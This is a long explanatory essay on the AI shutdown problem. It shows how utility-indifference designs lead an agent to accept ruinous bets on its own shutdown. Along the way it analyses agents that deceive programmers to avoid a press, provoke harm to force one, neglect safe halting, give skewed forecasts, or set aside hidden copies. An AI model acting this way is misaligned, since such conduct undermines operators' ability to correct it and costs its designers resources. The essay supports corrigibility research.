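# Bad bets and arbitrage on shutdown by agents designed to be indifferent to it

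## The shutdown button, the two utility functions and what a bet reveals

The shutdown problem is to design an artificial agent that switches itself off when its operators press a button and has no reason to interfere with the button beforehand. It belongs to the theory of corrigibility, which studies agents that tolerate or help with correction by the people who built them. One family of designs, called utility indifference, removes the agent's reason to interfere by having it score its plans as if the press could not happen, had a fixed probability, or had no cause. As a result, the agent will accept bets on its own shutdown that lose heavily at the true odds, and anyone who knows those odds can profit by taking the other side.

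Indifference looked attractive because, by default, an agent has reason to resist shutdown. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, uses the stock example of an agent that makes paperclips. A correct forecast that fewer paperclips will exist if someone turns it off is enough to make the agent resist, even if it has no drive to survive. Writing a shutdown routine into its code does not solve the problem, because an agent that can rewrite its code and work out how the routine affects paperclip production has a reason to delete it.

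Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made what Arbital counts as the first technical proposal. In *Utility indifference* (2010), he imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint of defection. An AI with something to lose from the explosion would have to seize the explosives, the detonator or the person before defecting. If the AI counted an explosion as no worse than success, its easiest plan for defecting would leave the detonator alone, because every extra step could fail.

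### Expected utility

The designs all start from expected utility, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, its utility, that measures how strongly an agent prefers it. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by that outcome's probability given the act. An expected utility maximizer picks the act with the highest expected utility.

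The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates expected utility with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying it has a utility of 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it at home has a utility of 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Since 4 is less than 5, the walker should take the umbrella.

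Adding 100 to every utility, or doubling them all, doesn't change any choice, but changing the relative sizes of the gaps between them can. If the same three outcomes, ranked in the same order, had utilities of 2, 4 and 8, leaving the umbrella would have the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4.

Adding 3 units to the rainy outcomes only raises the expected utility of both acts by 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, so the walker still chooses as before. But that holds only because the walker cannot influence the weather. A walker who could make it rain would have a new reason to do so. The shutdown problem arises because an agent often can influence whether its operators press the button.

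### A model in three steps

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) reduces the problem to a small formal model. The agent takes a first action, a1, from a finite set A1, then makes a single observation, o, from a finite set O. A subset of O, called Press, contains the observations that show the programmers have pressed the button. Finally, the agent takes a second action, a2, from a set A2, which includes shutting down.

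For each first action the agent has a probability p(o ; a1) for each observation. A first action can therefore raise or lower the chance of a press, and this is how the model makes room for deceiving the programmers or blocking their access to the button. The agent has one utility function, U(a1, o, a2), and plans backwards. It works out the best second action for every combination of first action and observation, written A2(a1, o), and then picks the first action with the largest value of

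Σ p(o ; a1) × U(a1, o, A2(a1, o)),

where the sum runs over all the observations in O.

U is built from two other utility functions. The normal utility function, U_N, is the programmers' first attempt at writing down what they want, and the agent should maximize it while the button is unpressed. It may contain mistakes, which is why they want a button. After a press, the agent should instead maximize the shutdown utility function, U_S. Soares and colleagues assume that the programmers already have a good U_S, but admit that this is unrealistic. For instance, an agent constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it let go of all its heavy machinery at once.

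What remains is to combine U_N and U_S into a single U. The paper sets five requirements:

1. After a press, U must favour shutting down.
2. U must give the agent no reason to prevent a press.
3. U must give the agent no reason to press the button itself or to bring about a press in some other way.
4. U must favour building subagents and successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.
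5. Otherwise, the agent should maximize U_N.

The shutdown button stands for correction in general, in a form simple enough to prove theorems about. Nobody working on the problem expected to build a literal one.

### Why simply joining the functions fails

The pressed branch is the set of possible futures in which the button is pressed, and the unpressed branch is the set of all others. The most direct way to build U is to use U_N in the unpressed branch and U_S in the pressed branch. In the simplest version, U_S gives a constant c_high if the agent shuts down after a press and a smaller constant c_low if it does not. Any such pair of constants makes the agent shut down after a press. But before the press, the size of c_high matters a lot, for the same reason as with the walker who can make it rain.

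Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent's ordinary plan is worth 10 by U_N if the button is not pressed, and that the chance of a press is 0.4. The plan's expected utility is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × c_high, or 6 + 0.4 c_high. A second plan spends some effort on deceiving the programmers, so it is worth only 9 without a press, but it cuts the chance of a press to 0.1. Its expected utility is 8.1 + 0.1 c_high, so the agent prefers it to the ordinary plan whenever c_high is below 7. A third plan, to provoke the programmers, is also worth 9 without a press but raises the chance of a press to 0.7. Its expected utility is 2.7 + 0.7 c_high, so the agent prefers it to the ordinary plan whenever c_high is above 11.

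Soares and colleagues prove both halves in general. The agent prefers any given action that is worse by U_N than the ordinary one if the action lowers the probability of a press and c_high is low enough, or if it raises that probability and c_high is high enough. They regard the second failure as potentially very dangerous, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately cause harm to get the programmers to press it.

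The range of safe values for c_high, where neither trick benefits the agent, depends on how much utility the agent loses by deceiving or provoking the programmers. In the example that loss is 1, and the safe range is 7 to 11. If the loss is 0.1 instead, the range shrinks to 9.7–10.1, and as the loss falls towards zero, the range narrows to 10, the value of the unpressed branch.

Soares and colleagues think that adding penalties to deter manipulation is a poor approach. The agent would still have a reason to influence the programmers, and therefore to search for methods that the definition of "manipulation" misses. They compare this to fixing a toaster design that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil, which a sensible engineer would not do.

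The remaining option is to make the pressed branch worth as much as the unpressed one. A well-chosen constant is enough in the simplest version of the model, but not in richer settings, where the value of the unpressed branch changes as the agent acts and learns. If an initially indifferent agent wins the lottery, it has more to lose from shutdown, which gives it a reason to prevent shutdown. After a heavy loss, it has a reason to seek shutdown.

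With compensation, the value of the pressed branch can also vary with the agent's first action. After a press, the agent receives U_S plus a correction term equal to what it would have expected from U_N without a press minus what it expects from U_S after one. The agent therefore expects the same utility in both branches, whatever first action it takes, and gains nothing by making a press more or less likely.

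### What a bet reveals

Bets can reveal how an agent weighs the two branches, and they have long been used to study human belief. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a bet that pays £1 if it rains and nothing otherwise. The bet is worth 80p to someone who thinks rain is 80 per cent likely and whose utility is simply the money gained. Buying it for 70p brings an expected gain of 0.8 × 30p − 0.2 × 70p = 10p. The highest price a person will pay for the bet therefore measures their degree of belief in rain.

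The measurement is accurate only if a pound matters equally in both kinds of weather. Someone might think rain is exactly as likely as not, but value a pound twice as much in the rain, when taxis are the only way home. This person will pay up to about 67p for the same bet. The price reflects the weight the bettor gives to an outcome, which is the product of how likely the outcome seems and how much the stake matters if it occurs.

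The size of the stake can also distort the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Daniel Bernoulli's observation that a rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance at 20,000, while a poor man may not, because an extra ducat matters less to someone who already has many. The simple rules below measure gains and losses in utility, or in sums of money small enough that this effect doesn't matter.

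A contract might pay the agent g if the programmers leave the button alone and cost it l if they press it. The contract is a side bet if accepting it does not change p, the probability of a press. In the three-step model, accepting and declining are then two first actions with the same p. If the contract also changed p, the agent's choice would depend on its attitude to the button as well as its attitude to the bet.

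An ordinary expected utility maximizer that values the stake equally in both branches takes this side bet only when

(1 − p) × g > p × l.

Equivalently, the agent will risk at most (1 − p)/p units for each unit it stands to win. If the probability of a press is 0.1, it should risk up to 9 units to win 1, and if the probability is 0.5, it should risk at most 1 unit to win 1. For the opposite contract, which pays g after a press and costs l otherwise, the condition is p × g > (1 − p) × l.

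Valuing the stake equally in both branches is a substantial condition, because an agent whose U_S depended only on whether it had shut down would lose no utility by paying l after a press. Its designers would still lose the stake. If the stake is money from a budget the agent manages, the designers can use that money whether or not the agent is running, so they have good reason to want a dollar lost in the pressed branch to count as much as a dollar gained in the other. A bad bet is therefore one that loses in expectation under the true probabilities, measured in the goods the designers care about.

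An observer can also use the rule to infer an agent's weights from the bets it accepts. Suppose a design gives the pressed branch a weight w, which may differ from p, when it scores an action. The agent then takes the first contract when (1 − w) × g > w × l. To find w, the observer can hold g fixed and raise l until the agent refuses, at which point w = g/(g + l).

If an agent will risk up to 99 to win 1, its branch weight is 1/100. If the true probability of a press is 0.1, a contract close to that limit has an expected value of about 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 99 = −9. An ordinary maximizer would risk at most 9 to win 1.

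### Conditioning and intervention

There are two standard ways to score a plan as if the programmers will not press the button, and they can give different scores.

The usual illustration is a barometer. A fall in atmospheric pressure lowers the barometer's reading and soon afterwards brings a storm, so low readings and storms go together although neither causes the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) explains this with an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey.

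The numbers here come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), which uses them for a problem with the same causal structure, in which a potassium deficiency causes both a taste for bananas and migraines. Suppose the pressure is low on 200 out of 1,000 days. The barometer reads low on 180 of those days and, by error, on 80 of the other 800. Storms come on nine in ten low-pressure days and on one in ten of the rest, whatever the barometer reads.

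Conditioning on a low reading means looking only at the days when the reading is low, along with everything that tends to accompany a low reading. Of those 260 days, 170 have storms, so the probability of a storm given a low reading is 170/260, or about 0.65. In symbols, P(storm | low reading) = P(storm and low reading) / P(low reading).

Intervening means setting the reading by hand, for example by opening the case and fixing the needle at "low". The needle no longer responds to the air, so we can't infer the pressure from its position, and the probability of a storm is the same as on any day, 260/1,000 or 0.26. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this probability as P(storm | do(low reading)). In a causal diagram, the intervention deletes the arrows that run into the barometer from its causes and leaves every other arrow in place. The reading therefore still has its usual effects.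 If a family cancels its picnic whenever the needle is low, it will also cancel when someone has fixed the needle there.

An intervention on a variable has to be independent of that variable's usual causes. In *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*, Woodward (2007) describes an experimenter who sets a barometer's reading with a randomizing device that has no causal connection with the pressure. Lowering the reading by lowering the pressure would not count, because the drop in pressure would bring on the storm independently of the reading. The experimenter's free choice is not enough either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* points out that an experimenter might look at the pressure first and freely set the dial to match, and the dial would then still predict storms.

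A press of the shutdown button, like the barometer's reading, has causes, such as a failed test or an accident. Suppose an accident happens in one run out of ten, and the programmers press the button after every accident and at no other time. Conditioning on no press leaves only futures without an accident. Under do(no press), an accident still happens in one run out of ten, but the button isn't pressed.

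## Why a compensated agent accepts any odds that it will not be shut down

A compensated agent chooses its first action by conditioning on the button staying unpressed. This follows from the correction term that makes the agent expect the same utility whether or not the button is pressed, even though nobody writes the behavior directly into its utility function. The same term makes the agent willing to accept ruinous bets.

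### How the press drops out of the score

For a first action a, let E[U_N | not pressed; a] be the agent's expected normal utility over the futures in which it takes a and nobody presses the button. Let E[U_S | pressed; a] be its expected shutdown utility over the futures in which it takes a and someone does. In these symbols, the correction term is

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a].

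The agent's combined utility function U equals U_N if the shutdown button is not pressed and U_S + f(a) if it is. The first half of f(a) is a bonus that removes the agent's reason to prevent a press, and the second half is a penalty that removes its reason to cause one.

This definition looks circular because f depends on what the agent will do after a press, which depends on U, which contains f. Soares and colleagues resolve this by pointing out that f depends only on the first action. By the time the agent chooses its second action, f is a fixed number added to every option, so it can't change their ranking. After a press, the agent does whatever U_S ranks highest, so it shuts down when told to.

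Now let p be the probability of a press if the agent takes a. Its score for a works out in three steps:

1. Averaging over the two branches gives E[U; a] = (1 − p) × E[U_N | not pressed; a] + p × (E[U_S | pressed; a] + f(a)).
2. Writing out f(a) inside the last bracket adds E[U_N | not pressed; a] and subtracts E[U_S | pressed; a]. The two U_S terms cancel, and only E[U_N | not pressed; a] remains.
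3. The two branches now have the same value, so E[U; a] = (1 − p + p) × E[U_N | not pressed; a] = E[U_N | not pressed; a].

Both p and U_S have dropped out. The designers wanted p to drop out, because an agent whose score doesn't depend on the probability of a press has no reason to change that probability. But without U_S, nothing in the pressed branch affects the agent's first action. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent chooses this action exactly as a maximizer of U_N would if that maximizer believed the button would stay unpressed, whether or not the agent itself believes this.

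The same cancellation already occurs in Armstrong's 2010 proposal, which has one utility function, u, and an event X that may or may not happen. For each possible history up to X, Armstrong adjusts the utility of the futures in which X happens by subtracting their average utility and adding the average utility of the futures in which X doesn't happen. He proves that the probability of X then has no effect on the agent's decisions before X. He intended this as the merit of the design, but whether a bet on X is worth taking depends on that probability, so an agent that decides the same way at 0.01 and at 0.99 can't distinguish good odds from terrible ones.

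The derivation requires p to be strictly between 0 and 1. If the agent became certain of a press, there would be no unpressed futures to average over, and the formula would divide zero by zero. Armstrong noticed this problem and suggested tying X to something like a quantum measurement, whose outcome the agent can't become certain of in advance, however much it learns. For any p below 1, however close, the score is well defined and the pressed branch doesn't affect it.

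### The any-odds rule

Suppose an agent is offered a side bet that pays g if nobody presses the button and loses l if somebody does. Accepting it raises E[U_N | not pressed; a] by g and lowers E[U_S | pressed; a] by l. The agent's score is equal to the first expectation, so it rises by g. The agent therefore accepts whenever g is positive, however large l is and however likely the press.

The compensated agent would never refuse, however far an observer raised l to find its branch weight, so its branch weight is zero. For the same reason, the agent turns down every contract that costs it something if the button is not pressed and pays out if it is. It would not risk one cent for a million dollars paid after a press, even if a press were 99 per cent likely.

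To see where the loss goes, suppose the agent expects 10 from U_N if the shutdown button is not pressed and 4 from U_S if it is. Someone then offers it a bet in which it gains 1 if the button is not pressed and loses 3 if it is.

| | Decline | Accept |
|---|---|---|
| U_N in the unpressed branch | 10 | 11 |
| U_S in the pressed branch | 4 | 1 |
| Correction term f | 6 | 10 |
| Pressed branch after correction | 10 | 11 |
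| Agent's score at any p | 10 | 11 |

The correction term grows by 4, of which 3 cancel the loss if there is a press and 1 matches the gain if there isn't. The correction changes only the agent's utility, so the designers still lose 3 units after a press. If the probability p of a press is 1/2, the bet's true expected value is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1. The bet is worth taking only if p is below 1/4.

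If someone presses the shutdown button, the agent scores 11 by its own measure with the bet and would have scored 10 without it. Soares and colleagues observe that the agent counts such a choice as a net gain even when it is shut down.

The designers might try to prevent this by fixing f at 6 before anyone offers the bet. The pressed branch would then be worth 1 + 6 = 7 to an agent that accepted, and its score for accepting would be 11 − 4p. That exceeds 10 only when p is below 1/4, so the agent would bet sensibly. But if it accepted when p was 0.1, it would have 11 in the unpressed branch and 7 in the pressed branch, so it would give up some utility to stop the programmers from pressing the button. Recalculating f removes that motive, but it also compensates the agent for losing the bet.

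A compensated agent accepts the bet in the ledger because it considers only the case in which the button is not pressed. This goes beyond overlooking its own influence on the odds. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, criticizes a different design by comparing it to a tax-dodger who reasons that, whether or not he is going to jail, he would be better off not having paid, so there is no point in paying. The dodger ignores the fact that paying makes jail less likely, but he does consider both cases. His reasoning gives no argument for the bet, because the bet leaves the agent worse off if the button is pressed.

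Soares and colleagues state the rule more generally, for any two first actions, even if their values of p differ. If one action is better than the other by ε in the unpressed branch and worse by δ in the pressed branch, the agent prefers that action "no matter how small ε or how large δ". A side bet is the special case in which ε is g and δ is l.

### One paperclip against a million

The loss in the ledger is in U_S, so one could defend the agent by saying that it followed its instructions to maximize U_N until someone presses the button. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* (Audere, 2023), a post on the online forum LessWrong, describes a bet that rules out this defence.

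The agent's U_N counts the paperclips that exist one year from now. The agent can bet on its own shutdown by placing the bet in a sealed container that nobody will open for 364 days. A researcher will then have one paperclip made if the button has not been pressed, or a million destroyed if it has. The seal keeps the bet from influencing the programmers, who will have decided whether to press the button long before the payout. The destroyed paperclips reduce U_N whether or not the agent is still running. A U_N maximizer with accurate beliefs would refuse the bet unless a press was extremely unlikely. The compensated agent accepts because its score never includes the value of U_N when the button is pressed.

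The true expected change in the number of paperclips is (1 − p) × 1 − p × 1,000,000, or 1 − 1,000,001p. The bet breaks even when p is about one in a million.

| Probability of a press | True expected change in paperclips (rounded) | Change in the agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | +0.9 | +1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | −9 | +1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | −999 | +1 |
| 1 in 10 | −99,999 | +1 |
| 1 in 2 | −500,000 | +1 |
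| 99 in 100 | −990,000 | +1 |

A commenter on the post suggested an agent that cares only about what happens while its switch is on. Someone replied that such an agent would bet a million dollars against one cent that nobody will turn it off. That bet loses money on average if the chance of shutdown exceeds about one in a hundred million.

No published experiment appears to have offered AI systems bets on their own shutdown, so the case rests on derivations. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) comes closest, with a game for large language models. A model chose 1, 2 or 3 and earned that many points, but choosing 3 also brought a shutdown, ranked from 0 to 10. The points didn't depend on whether a shutdown occurred, so the choices can't reveal a branch weight.

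### What a bad bet requires

The any-odds rule describes what the agent is willing to do. Whether anyone loses by it depends on three further conditions.

These bets harm the designers only if the stake still matters to them after the shutdown button is pressed. Money does, but computing time that the agent can't use once shut down does not. A better U_S would not protect the money, because the correction term would fully offset any penalty, however large, that U_S assigned to losing a dollar if the button is pressed.

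The contract also has to pay the agent if the button is not pressed and charge it if the button is pressed. The other side must be able to collect from the agent's budget after shutdown, which it can't do if the agent's contracts lapse then. A bet on an unrelated coin toss causes no trouble either. The chance of heads is the same whether or not the button is pressed, so the agent prices the bet correctly.

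Finally, an agent disposed to take insane bets might never encounter one, as someone pointed out in the discussion under Audere's post. A firm that checks every contract its agent signs may well catch an offer to trade a cent against a million dollars, but it is less likely to catch a bet that is part of an ordinary plan and has no one on the other side.

### What limits the loss

The agent's own rule doesn't limit how much it will stake, so any limit has to come from its circumstances. If the agent can lose at most B when the button is pressed, its expected loss from side bets is at most p × B, where p is the probability of a press. With a budget of $200,000 and a 5 per cent chance of a press, the expected loss is at most $10,000. Spending caps and restrictions on signing contracts therefore help limit the loss, whether or not the agent's preferences are sound.

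A cap on the agent's budget limits losses less than it appears to, though. A pledge that falls due only after the button is pressed costs the agent nothing if the button is not pressed, so the agent has no reason not to pledge the same $200,000 to several parties. The creditors would then bear the excess, or the designers would if a court held them liable. The probability p may also rise above 5 per cent, because anyone who stands to collect after a press has a motive to provoke one, and the agent has no motive to stop them.

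Competition among bettors on the other side would improve the agent's odds. The agent accepts any positive g but prefers a larger one, so well-informed bidders would outbid each other until the odds were close to fair. The expected loss in money would then be small. But a bidder can offer a larger g by asking for a larger l, and the agent doesn't care about l. It would end up staking everything it could pledge on not being shut down, at roughly fair odds. Pressing the button would then empty the designers' account, just when they might most need the money to fix whatever made them press it.

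### Ordinary plans as bets

Many everyday decisions offer a small benefit if work continues normally but risk a large loss if it stops suddenly. A compensated agent always takes the small benefit.

Borrowing is the closest to an explicit bet. Suppose an agent that runs a business needs a one-year loan. One lender charges $50,000 in interest. Another charges $40,000 but adds a $500,000 fee if the agent's operators shut it down within the year. The second loan is $10,000 better if the agent is not shut down and $490,000 worse if it is. At a 10 per cent chance of shutdown, choosing the second loan loses $40,000 in expectation. It is the better loan only if the chance is below 2 per cent, but the agent chooses it whatever the chance is.

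Insurance against shutdown is the same trade in reverse. A policy costs $1,000 and pays $50,000 towards the clean-up if the agent is shut down halfway through a job. If the chance that the button is pressed is 10 per cent, the expected payout is $5,000, but the agent still won't buy the policy, because the premium is a pure loss if the button isn't pressed.

The agent also undervalues insurance against events that tend to lead to a press of the shutdown button. Suppose one run in ten has an accident, and the programmers press the button after nine accidents out of ten and never otherwise. The button then goes unpressed in 91 per cent of runs, and 1 per cent of runs have an accident but no press, so the chance of an accident given no press is about 1.1 per cent. A policy that pays $10,000 after an accident has an expected payout of $1,000, but the agent will pay only about $110 for it. The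 more reliably the programmers respond to accidents, the less the agent will pay to insure against them. An agent that could tie the button to bad news by itself would have an outcome pump.

Soares and colleagues describe an agent that doesn't prepare for an orderly stop. The agent is starting a construction project and has to write the software that will control the heavy machinery. It could make the machines halt safely when someone presses the button, but if this takes any extra time or computing power, the agent won't do it, even if U_S heavily penalizes machines that keep running. Soares and colleagues mention that a later version of indifference by Armstrong avoids this failure, but that agents built that way still take bad gambles.

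A commenter on Audere's post similarly describes building factories and laboratories that would need a careful wind-down as a bet against shutdown, and conservative work that can stop at any moment without real loss as a bet on it. Every long project falls somewhere between the two. A compensated agent will choose the factory over the interruptible work if the factory has even a slight advantage in normal operation.

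Soares and colleagues leave open how much an agent should give up to stay easy to stop, but they warn against answering "at all costs", since an agent might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. The ordinary betting rule suggests an answer. If the chance of a press is 10 per cent, saving 900 units in the pressed branch justifies giving up as many as 100 in the other, but a compensated agent would not give up any.

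Another commenter questioned whether an agent with a shutdown button should make contingency plans to secure good outcomes for itself after the button is pressed. That is a fair worry about plans that benefit the agent, such as a hidden copy or a private fund, but the wind-down money and the halting software benefit the people still on the building site.

### When caution comes for free

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, set out conditions under which utility indifference keeps a human in control. One of these conditions, caution, rules out this problem by assumption. An agent is cautious if shutting it down would leave the human with an expected utility of at least zero, where zero is a neutral level. The paper includes caution because an agent could otherwise escape shutdown by making itself indispensable.

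A large enough bet against shutdown can discourage the programmers from pressing the button. If they learn that they will lose a million paperclips by pressing it, they have a reason not to, even when the agent is misbehaving. This is a side effect of the bet. The agent takes the bet to gain one paperclip, and it gains nothing from a lower probability of shutdown.

The result, Proposition 16 in the paper, concerns a compensated agent whose shutdown utility is simply a penalty for failing to shut down after a request. It has four conditions:

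1. Any first step that maximizes expected normal utility given no request leaves the human vigilant. A vigilant human asks for a shutdown whenever stopping the agent would be better, in expectation, than letting it continue.
2. After any such first step, the agent is still able to obey.
3. Whatever the agent does, there is some chance of a request and some chance of none.
4. Whatever the agent does, a shutdown would leave the human at zero or above.

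If all four conditions hold and the penalty is large enough, the human stays vigilant, the agent is cautious, and it obeys every shutdown request that arises. Carey and Everitt summarize the fourth condition as "caution must come for free".

Indifference does nothing to produce caution, so caution has to be assumed. The fourth condition requires it of every policy open to the agent, including the most reckless. The proof covers caution in one sentence by citing that condition, and the rest shows that a large enough penalty makes the agent obey. For bets, the condition means that no contract or plan within the agent's reach could push the human below the neutral level after a shutdown. The construction site fails the second condition if the agent can no longer stop the machines, and the paperclip bet fails the fourth unless the human has a very large cushion above the neutral level.

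Even when it holds, the fourth condition only sets a floor of zero on the human's utility after a shutdown. Suppose that utility matches the figures in the ledger, so it is 4 without the bet and 1 with it. Both are above zero, so the bet is allowed, although it loses 1 unit in expectation when the probability of a press is one half. A bet that lost 5 units after a press would lower the utility to −1 and break the condition. Free caution therefore limits the total loss to the 4 units above the floor, but the agent may still bet those units at any odds.

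The assumption is reasonable for the paper's running example, a chatbot, since a user can usually end a conversation without losing much. It is much less reasonable for a system running an electricity network, which Carey and Everitt mention as something that could be dangerous to switch off directly.

Carey and Everitt also propose an algorithm that considers only policies that satisfy a caution constraint. To check the constraint, the programmers would need the human's true utility function, and if they had that, they could build an agent to maximize it and would have much less need for a shutdown button. Carey and Everitt therefore suggest methods that favour actions with small or reversible effects, which don't require exact knowledge of human values. If the designers penalized a compensated agent for large or irreversible effects, they would have to apply the penalty when the agent signs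 the contract or adopts the plan, whether or not the button is later pressed, because the correction term cancels any penalty that applies only after a press.

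## Whether the agent has a false belief or does not care about one branch

A compensated agent will bet at any odds that nobody will shut it down. It might do this because it thinks a press of the shutdown button is impossible, or because it knows the true odds but its score doesn't depend on what happens to its stake in the branch where the button is pressed. Both explanations fit the same bets, but they lead to different forecasts and to different behavior after a press.

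### Effective disbelief

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) uses the term "effective disbelief" for an agent that behaves as if some event could never happen, whatever it believes. In the paper's example, an agent that is certain a coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds. So will an agent that is unsure how the coin will land but receives a fixed reward whenever it lands heads, because losing the bet doesn't reduce that reward.

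To see why the two agents agree, let Z be the event in question, P(Z) its true probability, and V(π) the expected reward of a plan π over the futures without Z. The disbelieving agent has struck out every future with Z and rescaled the rest, so its score for the plan is just V(π). The other agent gets a constant c whenever Z happens, so its score is

P(Z) × c + (1 − P(Z)) × V(π).

If no plan can affect P(Z), the first term is the same for every plan, and the second is V(π) times a fixed positive number. Both agents therefore rank all plans in the same order. Suppose the coin is fair, c is 0, and a bet wins 1 on tails and loses 100 on heads. The bet raises the disbelieving agent's score by 1 and the other agent's by 0.5, so both accept. Anyone who valued the stake equally on heads and tails would expect to lose 49.5.

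Armstrong and O'Rourke mean effective disbelief to be a tool. They describe a robot that hands out "18 and over" wristbands at a concert and later earns 1 point for each drink it serves to someone wearing one. Staff check one guest in a hundred, correct any mistake and fine the robot 1 point for it. The robot gives everyone a wristband, since the extra sales outweigh the rare fines. The designers can fix this by counting only the rewards from guests the staff check. One in three guests who look too young is in fact old enough, so giving such a guest a wristband is now worth 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, while withholding it is worth 0. The robot acts as if the staff check everyone, although it knows they rarely do. But it would also accept any loss on unchecked guests for a slight gain on checked ones.

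A constant reward is enough only when the agent can't influence the event, because otherwise the agent may have a reason to block or cause it. The compensated agent scores V(π) whatever the probability of a press, so the agent matches the disbelieving agent even when its actions change that probability.

### Probability times stake

Armstrong derives a more general rule in a forum post, *Utility vs Probability*. To decide whether to accept a bet, an agent takes the difference the bet makes to its utility in each branch, pressed and unpressed, multiplies it by the probability of that branch, and adds the two results. Doubling the odds of a press therefore affects the agent's choice in the same way as doubling the difference in the pressed branch.

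For example, suppose the probability of a press is 0.2, and a bet wins 1 without a press and loses 3 with one. Its expected value is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so an ordinary agent accepts. Doubling the odds of a press, from 1:4 to 2:4, raises the probability to 1/3 and makes the bet worth 2/3 − 1 = −1/3. Doubling the loss instead makes it worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 6 = −0.4. The last two values differ by a factor of 1.2. This factor is the same for every bet, so the agent makes the same choices either way.

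An observer who infers a branch weight w from the agent's bets is therefore measuring a product. If one unit in the pressed branch counts m times as much to the agent as one unit in the other, then

w/(1 − w) = m × p/(1 − p),

where p is the agent's own probability of a press. A branch weight of zero means that p is zero or that m is zero, and no further bet of this kind will show which.

A commenter on Armstrong's post proves that a change in an agent's utilities can't always be replaced by a change in its beliefs. Designers can usually do the opposite, changing the utilities of an agent with accurate beliefs so that it acts like one with false beliefs, provided the accurate beliefs don't rule out anything that the false ones allow. But no change in probabilities can explain an agent that would pay to lose money after a press, because a probability can reduce the weight of a stake to zero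 but can't make it negative. A compensated agent would never pay to lose money in this way, so its bets are consistent with either a false belief about the press or indifference to what follows it.

### Whether the bets are irrational

If the agent really does know the odds, there is a simple argument that it makes no mistake by its own standard:

1. The agent uses the true probabilities.
2. It maximizes the expected value of a fixed utility function, U.
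3. In the pressed branch, U includes a correction term that cancels whatever the bet loses there.
4. A bet is irrational only if it lowers the expected value of the bettor's own utility function.

In the earlier example with a gain of 1 and a loss of 3, accepting the bet raises the agent's score from 10 to 11, so declining would be the mistake according to U. A bookmaker also cannot guarantee that the agent loses, because every bet the agent accepts leaves it ahead if nobody presses the button.

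The first premise is part of the design. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent knows and uses the true model of its world. In *AI caught by a module that counterfactually doesn’t exist*, Armstrong explains that when he writes that an AI "believes" something false, he is using shorthand for utility indifference, and the AI has no false belief.

The second premise needs more care because the correction term is calculated from the agent's own expectations. *Utility vs Probability* points out that designers can double the utilities in one branch from outside, but can't make the two branches equal without access to the agent's probabilities. A correction that makes them equal may also stop working later. For example, an agent might value heads and tails equally until someone it dislikes bets on heads. Armstrong's 2010 proposal deals with this by giving each possible history before the event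 its own correction. The result is still a fixed utility function, though a very complicated one.

The fourth premise is common in decision theory, but it makes rationality easy to achieve. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, shows that any behavior counts as rational under a reward function that gives 1 point for exactly that behavior and 0 for anything else. He uses this to defend his own design against the charge that a sufficiently intelligent agent would remove its safety mechanisms. The same observation weakens the defence of the compensated agent, because showing that an agent maximizes some function doesn't show that the function was worth maximizing.

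The designers wanted the agent to pursue U_N, and the correction term doesn't replace the money or paperclips they lose. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* makes this objection a requirement called "sane pure bets". If two actions carry the same probability of shutdown, the agent should prefer the one with the higher expected value under the utility function its designers want it to pursue. The compensated agent violates this requirement even with perfect beliefs. The fault is therefore in the choice of U, and teaching the agent more about the odds won't correct it.

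Irrationality in the formal sense may be acceptable. A commenter on the same post proposed an agent whose choices apparently don't maximize any utility function. The commenter concluded that it "must be irrational in some way" but leaned towards thinking designers would want it anyway.

### Where the two descriptions come apart

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the shutdown button will be pressed, and the operators ask the agent for a forecast. An agent that falsely believes the button won't be pressed answers zero. A compensated agent has the right figure, but the operators need to read it from the part of the system that makes predictions. If they reward the agent for accurate forecasts, the reward becomes a side bet on the press. The agent will then forecast "no press", because that earns the most reward in the unpressed branch, the only branch it cares about.

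Disbelief in a press also distorts the agent's other predictions. In the earlier insurance example, an agent that has ruled out a press expects accidents in only about 1.1 per cent of runs, and it would give this figure to anyone planning an emergency service. A compensated agent pays just as little for accident insurance, but it predicts accidents at the true rate of 10 per cent. If it sees a programmer walking towards the button, it can conclude that the programmer is going to press it, while the disbelieving agent has to explain the walk some other way.

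The two agents also respond differently to evidence. Suppose the designers want an agent to act as if the chance of a press were 1 per cent when it is really 10 per cent. They could give it a prior probability of 1 per cent, but after watching enough runs it would learn the true rate and bet accordingly. Or they could leave its beliefs alone and make stakes in the pressed branch count one-eleventh as much, which turns odds of 1:9 into odds of 1:99. That agent would still act as if the chance were 1 per cent after a million runs. This difference disappears if the designers want the agent to act as if the chance were exactly zero, because evidence can't raise a prior of zero.

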